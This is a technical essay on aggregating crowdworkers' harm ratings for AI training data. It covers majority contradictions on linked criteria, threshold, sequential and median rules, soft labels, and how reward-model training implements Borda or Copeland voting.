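A team can use the same threshold for every answer if it accepts that some questions will get no label. On a form with an OR rule and $m$ criteria, the accepted answers never contradict each other if more than $m/(m+1)$ of the raters support each one. This threshold is 75% for three criteria and about 94% for 16.

This works because a contradiction would need $m+1$ accepted answers, and the shares of raters who gave them would add up to more than $m$. At least one rater would then have given all $m+1$ answers, which no consistent rater does. Dietrich and List show that no lower shared threshold guarantees consistency in general.

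The rule gives up completeness, which leaves many questions undecided when the panel is small. A panel needs at least $m+2$ raters before it can accept an answer that one of them rejects. With 16 criteria that means 18 raters, and any smaller panel has to be unanimous. In the earlier example of five raters who each flag each of 16 criteria with probability 5%, about 93% of items would get no verdict.

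The verdict can also be left blank when the accepted answers to the criteria imply one. Suppose three of five raters each tick a different one of three criteria and the other two tick nothing. Four of the five raters say "no" to each criterion, which is enough to accept all three "no" answers. Under the OR rule, those answers imply "safe", but the raters split three to two for "harmful", so the verdict gets no label. Code that fills in the blank would store "safe" against the majority verdict, just as the premise-based procedure does. According to Dietrich and List, on such forms only a unanimity requirement guarantees that the panel also accepts whatever its accepted answers imply. A team that uses a lower threshold should leave such verdicts blank and send the items to a reviewer.

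### Deciding the questions in a fixed order

Committees often take up one question at a time and treat earlier decisions as binding. If those decisions settle the next question, the committee doesn't vote on it. Software can process completed rating forms the same way. This procedure violates independence, because the votes on one question can determine the label of another.

The premise-based procedure is an example in which the verdict comes last. In the driving-advice case, any three of the four majority answers are compatible, so the majority decides the first three questions and is overruled on the fourth. If "misinformation" comes last instead of the verdict, the stored form contains a finding of misinformation that two of the three raters rejected. If "unfair bias" comes last, the form contains a finding of unfair bias instead.

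Dietrich and List describe a government of three ministers. A majority thinks that country X has no weapons of mass destruction, a majority thinks that action is right if and only if it has them, and a majority wants to act. If the ministers settle the facts and the principle first, they must not act. If they start with the action and the principle, they must conclude that the weapons exist. Dietrich and List find the second order more disturbing, because the ministers then derive a fact from what they want to do. A rating form that puts the verdict first has the same fault when a criterion is factual, such as whether a statistic is genuine.

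They also prove that the order can matter unless ordinary voting with the same thresholds would already give consistent answers and accept everything those answers imply. Majority voting on an OR form does not meet this condition, so the choice of order can always change some labels.

Anyone who sets the order can exploit this, and so can a rater who knows the order. Suppose the order is verdict, "facilitates harm", "unfair bias", "misinformation". Rater 1 believes the statistic is genuine and doesn't want the panel to record "misinformation". Rater 1 therefore falsely ticks "unfair bias", which gives that criterion a second vote. The harmful verdict now has a reason, so the panel can vote on "misinformation" and rejects it by two to one. Crowdworkers who never learn the order can't plan this, but the team should still write the order down before it sees any labels.

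### Choosing the form with the fewest differences

Software can also choose the valid completed form that differs from the raters' submitted forms on the fewest answers in total. Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues (2018) call this the *median rule* in *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties*, and other researchers call it the Kemeny rule. This rule also violates independence. These are the scores for the driving-advice reply.

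| Candidate form | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Total differences | Total without the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Harmful, first criterion only | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Harmful, first two criteria | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Harmful, all three criteria | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

The three "harmful for one reason" forms, one for each criterion, tie for the lowest total, at 4 each. The developer can store the verdict and leave the criteria blank, or break the tie by a rule chosen in advance.

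The last column shows that the result depends on whether the verdict counts as a question. If the software compares only the criteria, "safe" wins by 3 to 4. The rule is then the same as the premise-based procedure, because the majority answer on each criterion is the one the fewest raters disagree with.

When the majority labels on an OR form contradict each other, the result depends on just two numbers. Let $V$ be the share of raters with a "harmful" verdict and $v$ the share who flag the most-flagged criterion. Changing the verdict to "safe" adds $2V-1$ differences per rater, and changing that criterion to "yes" adds $1-2v$. The second change is cheaper, and the label is therefore "harmful", if

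$$V+v>1.$$

A unanimous "harmful" verdict always passes this test, because at least one rater must have ticked a criterion. The rule therefore avoids the most serious objection to the premise-based procedure. On long forms, however, the two procedures will usually agree. For example, if a different 6% of raters tick each of ten criteria, 60% of raters call the item harmful, but $V+v$ is only 66% and the label is "safe".

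Small panels produce many ties. When two of three raters call a reply harmful for different reasons, $V+v$ is exactly 1, and "safe" ties with "harmful". The criminal appeal follows this pattern. The table shows the results for five raters.

| "Harmful" verdicts | Most flags on any criterion | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | safe |
| 3 | 2 | tie |
| 4 | 1 | tie |
| 4 | 2 | harmful |
| 5 | 1 or 2 | harmful |

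A developer can adjust the rule by counting each difference on the verdict $w$ times, which changes the condition to $w(2V-1)>1-2v$. Setting $w=0$ gives the premise-based procedure. With a very large $w$, the label always matches the majority verdict, and the software adds the most-flagged criterion as the reason. A large $w$ may suit a team that wants the conclusion-based label but needs a complete form to train on, as long as the team remembers that a majority rejected the stated reason.

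### Related rules and where they disagree

The *ranked agenda rule* is a sequential rule that accepts answers in order of majority size, largest first, skipping any that would contradict those already accepted. On an OR form, it overturns the narrowest of the conflicting majorities, as the median rule does.

The median rule and the ranked agenda rule can disagree widely on more complicated forms. In an example from Lang and colleagues, 17 people answer five linked questions, and their majority answers are inconsistent. The group can restore consistency by overturning one majority of 11 to 6 or two majorities of 10 to 7. The median rule overturns the larger majority, because that adds five differences between the group's answers and individual answers instead of six. The result is "yes" on all five questions. The ranked agenda rule keeps the larger majority, and the result is "yes" on only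 two.

The *Slater rule* changes as few majority answers as possible, regardless of how many votes support each one. It helps little with an OR form, because changing any one of the conflicting answers removes the contradiction. In the driving-advice case, "safe" ties with all three versions of "harmful for one reason".

The median rule need not choose the most commonly submitted form, either. *The Complexity Landscape of Outcome Determination in Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, de Haan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which 11 technicians know that component 1 has failed, or component 3, or both 2 and 4. Three technicians blame only component 1, three blame only component 3, one blames 3 and 4, and four blame 2 and 4. A majority clears each component, but at least one must have failed. The median rule selects component 3 alone, because that answer has 19 differences in total from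 the technicians' judgments about each component, while the most common answer, 2 and 4, has 20.

Giving up independence could make the label for one reply depend on ratings of an unrelated one. In their paper on agenda separability, Lang and colleagues prove that the median, Slater and ranked agenda rules avoid this. Under these rules, software can process two logically unconnected groups of questions separately and get the same result as processing them together. A rule that minimises the largest distance from any single rater lacks this property.

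### How hard the computation is

Endriss and colleagues study 11 rules that always give consistent results, including the median rule, and find that all of them are computationally hard in the worst case. The median rule is complete for $\Theta^p_2$, a class that contains all of NP, the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. An algorithm could solve any problem in $\Theta^p_2$ efficiently by consulting, a small number of times, a device that answers NP questions instantly, but no known algorithm solves all of them efficiently without such a device.

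This hardly matters for a rating form. An OR form with 16 criteria can be validly completed in 65,536 ways, and a computer can score all of them from the vote totals. With a pure OR rule, it only has to compare $V+v$ with 1. De Haan proves in *Parameterized Complexity Results for the Kemeny Rule in Judgment Aggregation* that the computation is manageable whenever the number of questions is small and the form states its constraints directly, even if the panel is large. In his later work on tractable languages, he attributes most of the hardness results to frameworks that allow any logical link between questions.

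Forms with many interlinked questions need better software. *Declarative Approaches to Outcome Determination in Judgment Aggregation*, by Conati, Niskanen and Järvisalo, presents exact algorithms for the median rule and several others. In tests on real preference data, their open-source programs handled much larger problems than an earlier approach.

### Use on annotation data

In *Collective Annotation of Linguistic Resources*, Endriss and Fernández were the first to systematically treat merging crowdworkers' labels as a social choice problem. They reject independence as a goal because an annotator's answers on other items can reveal a bias. Their model also allows constraints between labels. For example, if words A and B are synonyms, and so are B and C, then A and C can't be antonyms. They define a distance-based rule for such cases but don't test it, because their dataset has no interesting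 constraints. Without constraints, the rule just picks the most common answer to each question.

One study tested ways of discounting unreliable annotators, using data from 164 crowdworkers who judged whether one text follows from another. Each of the 800 pairs of texts received ten judgments. One method gives less weight to an answer that the annotator uses often. If someone answers "yes" twice and "no" eight times, each "yes" has a weight of 0.8 and each "no" a weight of 0.2. Another method settles the labels with the strongest majorities first and drops annotators who disagree with too many of those labels.

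| Method | Agreement with the expert labels |
|---|---|
| Majority, ties broken at random | 89.7% |
| Majority, ties broken towards "no" | 91.9% |
| Three versions of the bias correction | 90.8% to 91.5% |
| Dropping annotators after any disagreement | 86.6% |
| Dropping annotators after more than 15 disagreements | 92.5% |

The gains over majority voting are small and partly due to luck in how ties were broken. Annotators split five to five on 65 pairs, and majority voting with all of these ties broken towards "no" did better than any version of the bias correction. In a follow-up on the same data, *Empirical Analysis of Aggregation Methods for Collective Annotation*, Qing, Endriss and colleagues weighted annotators by how often they agreed with the most common answer and reached 93.3%. On two other tasks, about word meanings and types of question, the best methods beat choosing the most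 common answer by only two to three percentage points. None of these tasks linked several questions by a decision rule, so they could not test whether the methods prevent contradictions.

Thresholds are more common in practice. Kruger, Endriss and colleagues (2014), in *Axiomatic Analysis of Aggregation Methods for Collective Annotation*, note that researchers often combine majority voting with a minimum number of votes. *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators* (2026), for example, tests a voting method for marking opinions in text. The method groups matching annotations and discards any group with too few supporters. Such a minimum filters out stray annotations, but it makes linked labels consistent only if it meets Dietrich and List's inequalities.

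Endriss and Fernández also suggest that a team that suspects its annotators follow unwritten constraints can adopt one annotator's complete set of answers, which is the only way to guarantee that the result respects those constraints. For a harm form, software could choose the rater whose answers differ least from everyone else's. The stored form would be consistent if the raters' own forms are, and it would match any unanimous verdict. However, at least one rater has to answer every question, and the chosen rater's mistakes go into the record uncorrected. There appears to be no published test of this option, or of the median rule, on harm ratings with linked criteria.

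## Training on the distribution of answers instead of one label

A developer can avoid choosing a single answer by storing the share of raters who gave each answer and training the model to predict those shares. Researchers call these shares a *soft label* and a single winning answer a *hard label*. If three of five raters call a reply harmful, the soft label is 60% harmful and 40% safe. The contradiction between criteria and verdict then disappears from the training data. But a small panel gives only a rough estimate of the shares, and the developer can't tell from them whether a split came from disagreement or from mistakes.

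### The loss with a soft label

Suppose a share $v$ of the raters call a reply harmful, and the model gives "harmful" a probability of $q$. The *cross-entropy* loss is

$$L = -v\ln q-(1-v)\ln(1-q).$$

This is the ordinary log loss, averaged over the raters' votes. With $v=0.6$, the loss is 0.67 if the model answers 60% and 1.85 if it answers 99%. With the majority label "harmful", the loss at 99% would be only 0.01. For a question with more than two answers, the loss is $-\sum_a v_a\ln q_a$, where $a$ runs over the answers.

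*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) splits this loss into the entropy of the raters' answers and a *KL divergence*. The entropy measures how much the raters disagree and doesn't depend on the model. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the raters' shares and is zero only when the two match. Training can reduce only the KL divergence, so the loss is lowest at $q=v$.

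The training code doesn't need to accept fractions. It can draw one rater's vote at random for each item on every pass through the data and treat that vote as a hard label. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that this gives the same loss on average as training on the fraction. Each vote pushes the model's score by the difference between $q$ and that vote, and those pushes average to the difference between $q$ and $v$. A developer can also make every vote a separate training example, which gives the same loss except that items with more raters count for more.

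### Why shares cannot contradict the decision rule

Averaging the raters' answers is a form of *linear pooling*, which combines several people's probabilities by taking their mean. Camps, Mora and Saumell (2010), in *A General Method for Deciding about Logically Constrained Issues*, describe a jury by the fractions of its members who hold each consistent set of opinions. For a form with two criteria and an OR rule, let $x$ be the share of raters who flag both criteria, $y$ the share who flag only the first, $z$ the share who flag only the second, and $u$ the share who flag neither. Then

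$$v_1=x+y,\qquad v_2=x+z,\qquad V=x+y+z.$$

The four shares add up to 1, and a form that breaks the rule has a share of zero because no rater submitted one. The pooled result is therefore a probability distribution over valid forms.

In the criminal appeal, $x$ is zero and the other three shares are one third each. A third of the judges accept each ground, and two thirds would reverse the conviction. These shares are consistent with each other. The contradiction appears when majority voting rounds them to "no", "no" and "reverse", a set of answers that no judge could give.

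Shares only have to stay within the bounds given earlier, whereas yes/no labels have to satisfy the OR rule. Linear pooling also meets most of the conditions in List and Pettit's theorem, since it accepts every valid profile, treats raters equally and computes each share from the votes on that question alone. But it doesn't give a yes/no answer to each question, so the contradiction can return if somebody applies a separate cut-off to each share.

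### What to store

The shares for the separate criteria are not enough. In the two profiles below, three raters judge a reply on three criteria under an OR rule.

| | Each rater flags a different criterion | One rater flags all three, two flag none |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagging each criterion | 33% | 33% |
| Share with a "harmful" verdict | 100% | 33% |
| "Harmful" share if flags were independent | 70% | 70% |

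If a developer kept only the criterion shares and estimated the verdict share by treating the flags as independent, the estimate would be $1-(2/3)^3$, or about 70%. That is 30 points too low for the first profile and 37 points too high for the second.

Multiplying can fail even when each rater's own flags are independent. For the earlier pool of strict and lenient raters with 16 criteria, it would give a "harmful" share of 56% instead of the true 46%. Because the pool mixes the two kinds of rater, someone who flags one criterion is more likely to be strict, and so more likely to flag another.

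Storing the verdict share separately solves the immediate problem. With two criteria, it also lets the developer reconstruct every form, because the share who flagged both is $v_1+v_2-V$. With three or more criteria, the developer can't always reconstruct the forms, as these two panels of four show.

| | Panel A flags | Panel B flags |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | criteria 1, 2 and 3 | criteria 1 and 2 |
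| Rater 2 | criterion 1 | criteria 1 and 3 |
| Rater 3 | criterion 2 | criterion 2 |
| Rater 4 | criterion 3 | criterion 3 |

In both panels, two raters flag each criterion and all four call the item harmful, so the two panels have the same stored shares. If the company later drops criterion 1 from its policy, the "harmful" share falls to 75% in Panel A, where Rater 2 has no other objection, but stays at 100% in Panel B. Only the whole forms show this difference, and they take very little storage, since five raters and 16 criteria produce 80 yes/no answers per item.

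The model's design matters as much as the stored data. A model with one output per criterion and no output for the verdict can't learn the difference between the two profiles in the first table. If it computes the verdict by treating its criterion outputs as independent, training it on all four shares won't make its predictions match them. For the profile in which each rater flags a different criterion, the loss is lowest when the model predicts about 43% for each criterion and about 82% for the verdict, but the actual shares are 33% and 100%.

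A separate output for the verdict removes the need to compromise, but the model may then predict a "harmful" share below one of its criterion shares, which no panel could produce. Using one output for each valid form rules out that error, but takes eight outputs for three criteria and 65,536 for 16. On a long form, a language model can fill in the criteria one at a time, with each answer depending on the ones before it, and ordinary code can then derive the verdict. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of every share.

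Soft labels can also include raters' "unsure" answers. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, asked people about each digit an image might show. In one version of their labels, an "unsure" counted as much as a "yes", and in the other it counted half as much. Whichever version a team chooses, it should keep the original answers, because it can't recover them from the weighted totals.

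### Do models learn the shares?

Singh and colleagues trained small classifiers on hard and soft labels made from the same votes. One dataset has labels for whether one sentence follows from another, one has labels for how polite a text is, and one contains ambiguous photos.

| Dataset | Raters per item | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, soft labels | KL divergence, hard labels | KL divergence, soft labels |
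|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| Politeness | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| Photos | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Soft labels significantly improved accuracy only for the sentence pairs. They reduced the KL divergence on all three datasets, by 13%, 16% and 32%. (The paper's abstract gives 32% as the average, but that is the figure for the photos alone.) Some reduction was expected, because training on soft labels minimises the same quantity that the test measures. The correlation across items between the model's uncertainty and the raters' disagreement is more informative. It rose by 24% for politeness, the task most like harm rating, and by 119% for the sentence pairs.

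Some of the benefit that earlier studies found may have come from better labels rather than softer ones. When several people rate an item again, the most common answer can change, and a model trained on the new answers improves for that reason alone. Pavlovic and colleagues separated the two effects by collecting about six new judgments per digit image and making both majority labels and soft labels from them. On the handwritten digits that people disagreed about, soft labels (the version with half weight for "unsure") raised accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points over majority labels, depending on the model. Pavlovic and colleagues consider this less important than the gain in *calibration* (how well a model's predicted probabilities match reality) on the difficult images. A team testing soft labels on its own harm data should likewise build both kinds of label from one set of ratings and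 compare them.

The third Learning with Disagreements shared task, a public competition described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), tested a wider range of methods. Participants received four text datasets, on sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. For each item, teams could predict the share of raters who chose each answer, each rater's answer, or both. Fifteen teams submitted predictions.

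The three best systems overall predicted individual raters' answers first and then averaged the predictions into shares. The second-place system, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), gave a language model ten examples of a rater's past answers and prompted it to predict how that rater would judge a new item. This approach would suit a harm form, because predicting each rater's whole form captures the connections between criteria as well as the shares.

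But a system that ignored who the raters were and trained directly on the shares of each answer tied for first place on the irony dataset, where raters answered yes or no. The winning score was 0.422, against 0.518 for always predicting the most frequent distribution. The score adds the errors on "yes" and "no", so the predicted shares were off by about 21 and 26 percentage points respectively. The competition shows which ways of predicting disagreement work best, but not whether they beat majority voting, because Leonardelli and colleagues used deliberately simple baselines and did not include a model trained on majority labels. Every rater in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test whether systems can handle new raters, which a company whose crowdworkers change every month would need.

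Two other papers compare such methods with majority voting. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that models trained on clusters of raters who tend to agree did better on subjective tasks than models trained on majority labels or a separate model for each rater. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes an extensive 2025 study in which training on soft labels or on a separate example for each vote beat more complicated methods. The paper also warns that matching the raters' distribution is not the same as making good decisions.

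### Results on harmful text

Training on soft labels, the shares of raters who chose each answer, made little difference to accuracy in the experiment closest to harm labeling. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) used HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts, each labeled as hate speech, offensive or normal by three raters. On posts where the raters disagreed, a model trained on majority labels chose the majority answer 57.9% of the time and one trained on soft labels 57.7%. On posts where they agreed, both models were right about 80% of the time.

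Soft labels did lower the model's confidence in its wrong answers. On posts that split the raters between "hate speech" and "offensive", its average confidence when wrong was 65%, compared with 71% for the model trained on majority labels. A third model, with a separate output for each of 106 raters, averaged 50%, but its accuracy on these posts was also lower, at 54.5%.

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no change in training can fix these cases and that teams need to change how they collect labels instead. Their accuracy figures support this only weakly, because no model or person could score much higher on their test. If 60% of a large population would call a post hate speech and 40% would call it offensive, then among panels of three that split two to one, the majority will choose "hate speech" 60% of the time. A model that predicted the population's shares perfectly and always chose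 the more popular label would therefore be right 60% of the time, so an accuracy of 58% on posts like this one would be close to the limit. A fairer test of soft labels would compare the predicted shares with those from a much larger panel.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, an AAAI-26 conference paper. Each person rated five chatbot responses on five qualities, which gave 27,375 ratings, and each response had 3.1 raters on average. They then trained seven language models on these ratings to be less toxic, using five ways of handling disagreement about toxicity, and had another model score the results.

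| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest point on the scale | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Only responses with full agreement | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, which Ali and colleagues take as evidence that disagreement is a useful safety signal. But the methods also leave different amounts of training data. The 1,761 responses received 5,475 toxicity ratings, so majority voting discards at least two thirds of the training examples. Requiring full agreement keeps only about 15% of the responses.

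The results for averaged ratings are harder to explain this way. Averaging also gives one label per response and doesn't preserve disagreement, yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating. Unlike a majority vote, an average reflects how far the outvoted raters were from the rest on the five-point scale. The study therefore gives a good reason not to take majorities of graded ratings, but only indirect support for training on a distribution. On a yes/no question, rounding the average gives the same label as a majority vote, except in ties.

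A graded harm scale can also show how much a single number per item leaves out. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the same 150 chatbot requests, many deliberately chosen to be borderline, on a scale from 0 (benign) to 100 (extremely harmful). They then gave language models ratings for 100 of the requests and had them predict ratings for the other 50. GPT-5's predictions of a person's ratings were off by an average of 19.5 points when it was given that person's other ratings, and by 25.6 points when it was given only the mean ratings.

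A mean is bound to do worse at this, because one number can't match 100 different answers. It also hides the difference between a request that everyone rates 50 and one that half rate 0 and half rate 100. Li and colleagues did not train a model on the full distribution, so their benchmark shows how much modelling disagreement could help, but not whether soft labels achieve that gain. They found that the probabilities from WildGuard, an existing safety classifier, were closer to people's ratings (off by 36 points) than its yes/no labels were (off by 40).

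None of these experiments used a form with linked criteria. It follows from arithmetic that whole forms preserve the link between criteria and verdict, but how well a model learns that link from a few raters per item is still an open question.

### How rough the shares are

If a share $v$ of a large population would answer "yes", the share in a random panel of $n$ raters has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{v(1-v)}{n}}.$$

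The table gives this in percentage points.

| Raters | Population evenly split | 10% would answer "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 | 17 |
| 5 | 22 | 13 |
| 10 | 16 | 9 |
| 50 | 7 | 4 |
| 104 (as in DICES) | 5 | 3 |

When a population is evenly split on an item, a panel of five raters is still unanimous about 6% of the time, and the soft label then assigns 100% probability to one answer. Panels of this size also often miss rare objections. If 5% of people would flag a criterion, 77% of five-rater panels include none of them.

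Small panels limit what a test can show. The irony dataset in the shared task had about five raters per item. A system that predicted the population's share perfectly would still differ from such a panel by 19 points on average if the population were evenly split, and by 13 points if it were split 80 to 20. A good deal of the winning system's average error of 21 points therefore comes from chance in the ratings.

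Small panels harm training less than the table suggests. Their errors go in both directions, so a model that sees many similar texts can learn the right share even if each soft label is rough. This doesn't work with majority labels. Suppose 30% of people object to a certain kind of joke. Soft labels from panels of five average 30%, but a majority of five objects only 16% of the time, so a model trained on many majority labels learns 16%. A larger panel makes the error worse. With 101 raters, the majority label would almost always be "safe", and the model would learn that almost nobody objects.

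Gheibi and Ghazizadeh tested how panel size affects models trained on photos of ten kinds of object. They scored each model by its cross-entropy against the full set of human votes, so lower is better. With all the votes, soft labels scored 0.510 and majority labels 0.728. With only five votes per photo, soft labels scored 0.586. Drawing one of those five votes at random on each pass did slightly better, at 0.560, even though the two methods have the same loss on average. The advantage was larger for photos whose five votes poorly matched the full distribution. A plausible reason is that a fixed share, such as 80%, is easier for a model to memorise than a target that keeps changing. The result comes from only five repetitions, but drawing single votes is easy to try on harm data.

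A developer can also adjust the shares before training. *Regularised averaging* pulls each panel's share towards a prior expectation, such as the dataset average. Suppose one of five raters flags a criterion that raters flag 5% of the time overall. If the prior counts as much as five extra raters, the adjusted share is $(1+0.25)/10$, or 12.5%, instead of 20%.

*Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues, 2025) compares regularised averaging with a more elaborate method, a model that learned from earlier questions how to combine raters' answers. Thirty-nine crowdworkers in Thailand answered 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale. The researchers used the answers of up to 20 workers to predict the distribution of answers among the other 19. They repeated the comparison after reducing the answers to five points and to two.

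With yes/no answers, the learned method was hardly better than regularised averaging. On a five-point scale, it needed about 44% fewer raters to match averaging, and on an 11-point scale about 54% fewer. This is because averaging ignores some of the information in a graded answer, while a yes/no answer has no extra information to ignore. To estimate how many people would give a rating of 3 or less, for example, averaging counts the raters who did so and treats a 4 the same as an 11.

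A developer therefore loses little by using the simple method for a single yes/no harm question. If the developer can afford only a few raters, it may be better to have them use a graded scale, provided that someone defines how the decision rule uses the grades. A form with several linked criteria also contains more information than one yes/no answer, so a learned method might help there too, but Kagrecha and colleagues did not test that.

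### Mistakes and real disagreement

A soft label of 20% could mean that a fifth of people object to a reply, or that one of five raters clicked the wrong box. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish three sources of variation in ratings: real differences in how people read the item, errors from inattention, and forced choices between two reasonable answers. In their model, the errors and forced choices distort how the real differences appear in the observed shares.

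Rater mistakes distort the share of "yes" answers. Suppose 10% of people find a reply biased, and every rater has a 5% chance of ticking the wrong answer. The expected share of "yes" answers is $0.1\times0.95+0.9\times0.05$, or 14%. If the developer knows the error rate $e$, subtracting it from this share and dividing by $1-2e$ recovers the 10%. The developer can estimate $e$ from items with an obvious answer, though raters probably make more mistakes on difficult ones. The distortion is larger when the verdict is computed from many boxes, as with the stray ticks on the long DICES form. A model trained on the resulting share would learn to predict a minority concern that nobody has.

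Asking the same raters again separates error from opinion, whereas adding raters only makes the shares more precise. Suppose 60% of a panel answers "yes". If every rater has a firm view, each will repeat their answer in a second round. If instead each rater is torn and answers "yes" with 60% probability each time, about 48% will change their answer. The two panels produce the same soft label, but a developer who wants to represent people's values would treat them very differently.

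Muhumuza and colleagues used another kind of evidence, the words that HateXplain's raters had highlighted to justify their labels. For posts that divided raters between "hate speech" and "offensive", the researchers compared the highlights of pairs who chose different labels. In 58% of those pairs, the words both raters marked made up more than half of all the words either marked. So most of these pairs noticed mostly the same words but judged their severity differently, which is hard to attribute to careless reading. Some raters in the remaining pairs may still have been careless, and the researchers accept that with three raters per post they can't tell a considered minority view from a mistake.

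Who the raters are explains only part of their disagreement. In the study by Ali and colleagues, men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did, but agreement on toxicity was low even within groups, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44. In PluriHarms, demographic and psychological traits accounted for about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% once the researchers included interactions between traits. If a company splits its raters by demographic group and trains one model per group, most of the disagreement will remain within each group.

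The value of training on the distribution of answers depends on what the labels are for. Descriptive annotation is meant to record raters' differing views, so only their errors are unwanted. Prescriptive annotation asks raters to apply a single policy, so a 60 to 40 split usually points to misreadings or a gap in that policy, and a soft label teaches the model how often crowdworkers misapply the rule. That information may still help identify items to review, but the guideline still needs to be fixed.

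### What reward models do with split votes

Chatbot developers often collect comparisons instead of harm labels. A rater sees two responses and picks the better one, and a *reward model* learns to give each response a score. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. Most reward models use the *Bradley–Terry* formula, in which the probability that a rater prefers response $A$ to response $B$ is

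$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. If the model sees only these two responses and 60% of raters prefer $A$, the best fit is a difference of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Training on every vote therefore works like a soft label, since the scores record how close the vote was.

With more than two responses, the scores also have to settle conflicts between comparisons. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) argue that a loss function in such a system acts as a voting rule, whether or not its designers think of it as one. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) identify the rule for Bradley–Terry training as the *Borda count*, which scores each response by the probability that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative.

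The proof uses the fact that, at the lowest loss, changing any one reward slightly makes no difference to the loss. For response $y$, this means that its average predicted chance of winning must equal its actual average, which is its Borda score. The predicted chance always rises with the reward $r_y$, so a response with a higher Borda score must also have a higher reward. The result assumes that the developer knows the population's preferences for every pair and that the model can give each response any reward. Real reward models are trained on few comparisons and have to generalise, so they follow the Borda count only approximately.

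Halpern and colleagues note that many developers instead take the majority vote on each pair before training. The reward model then follows *Copeland's rule*, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win.

The two rules can choose different winners from the same votes. Suppose a user asks for a joke about a politician. Response A is sharp, B is mild and C is dull. Three of five raters rank them A, B, C. The other two find A offensive and rank them B, C, A.

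| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda score | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

Training on all the votes makes B the best response because every rater finds it at least acceptable. Taking majorities first makes A the best, and the two raters who ranked it last have no effect on the result. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a general tendency of the Borda count, which favours broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones and so can reward blandness. That may be an advantage for a developer worried about harm, but it is a value judgment built into the training code that no one voted for.

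Under the Borda count, the winner can also depend on which other answers are included. Without C, A would score 60% and B 40%, so A would win, even though no rater has changed their mind about A and B. This matters in practice because language models often produce many near-copies of the same answer. Every rater prefers B to C, so each added paraphrase of C raises B's score further above A's. A developer can reduce the effect by merging obvious duplicates before collecting comparisons, but Halpern and colleagues point out that responses with the same content and slightly different wording are harder to detect.

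## Turning a predicted distribution into an action

A model trained on soft labels predicts the share of raters who would give each answer. But a chatbot has to answer or refuse, and a platform has to keep a post or remove it. If the software turns each predicted share into a separate yes or no, the contradiction comes back.

### One cut-off for every share

Suppose a model predicts the shares for the driving-advice reply perfectly, and the software answers "yes" to every question whose share is above 50%.

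| | Facilitates harm? | Unfair bias? | Misinformation? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted share | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100% |
| Answer with a 50% cut-off | no | no | no | yes |

These are the majority labels again. A more accurate model wouldn't help, since these predictions are already exact.

A 30% cut-off gives four "yes" answers for this reply, but it fails on others. If a different 20% of raters flag each criterion, 60% call the reply harmful, and the software again answers "no" three times and "harmful" overall. Under an OR rule, a cut-off $t$ produces a contradiction whenever

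$$\max_k v_k \le t < V.$$

A cut-off avoids this on every reply only if it is zero, which is the one-flag policy, or so high that the software never flags anything. A neural network almost never predicts a share of exactly zero, so a cut-off of zero would remove nearly every reply.

### The lottery paradox

Henry Kyburg described a similar problem, the *lottery paradox*, in the early 1960s. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, a person can be 99.9999% sure that any given ticket will lose. If that is sure enough to believe it, they will believe of every ticket that it will lose, which implies that no ticket will win. But they know that one will. An OR rule links the tickets to the claim that some ticket wins, so the driving-advice reply is like a lottery with three tickets. The million-ticket lottery shows that even a very high cut-off fails if there are enough questions.

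Dietrich and List (2018), in *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs*, make the parallel exact by replacing the raters with possible worlds. A person who thinks three worlds equally likely has the same percentages as a panel of three raters produces. But a voting procedure can use every rater's form, while a rule for forming beliefs can use only the percentages, as can software that receives one predicted share per question.

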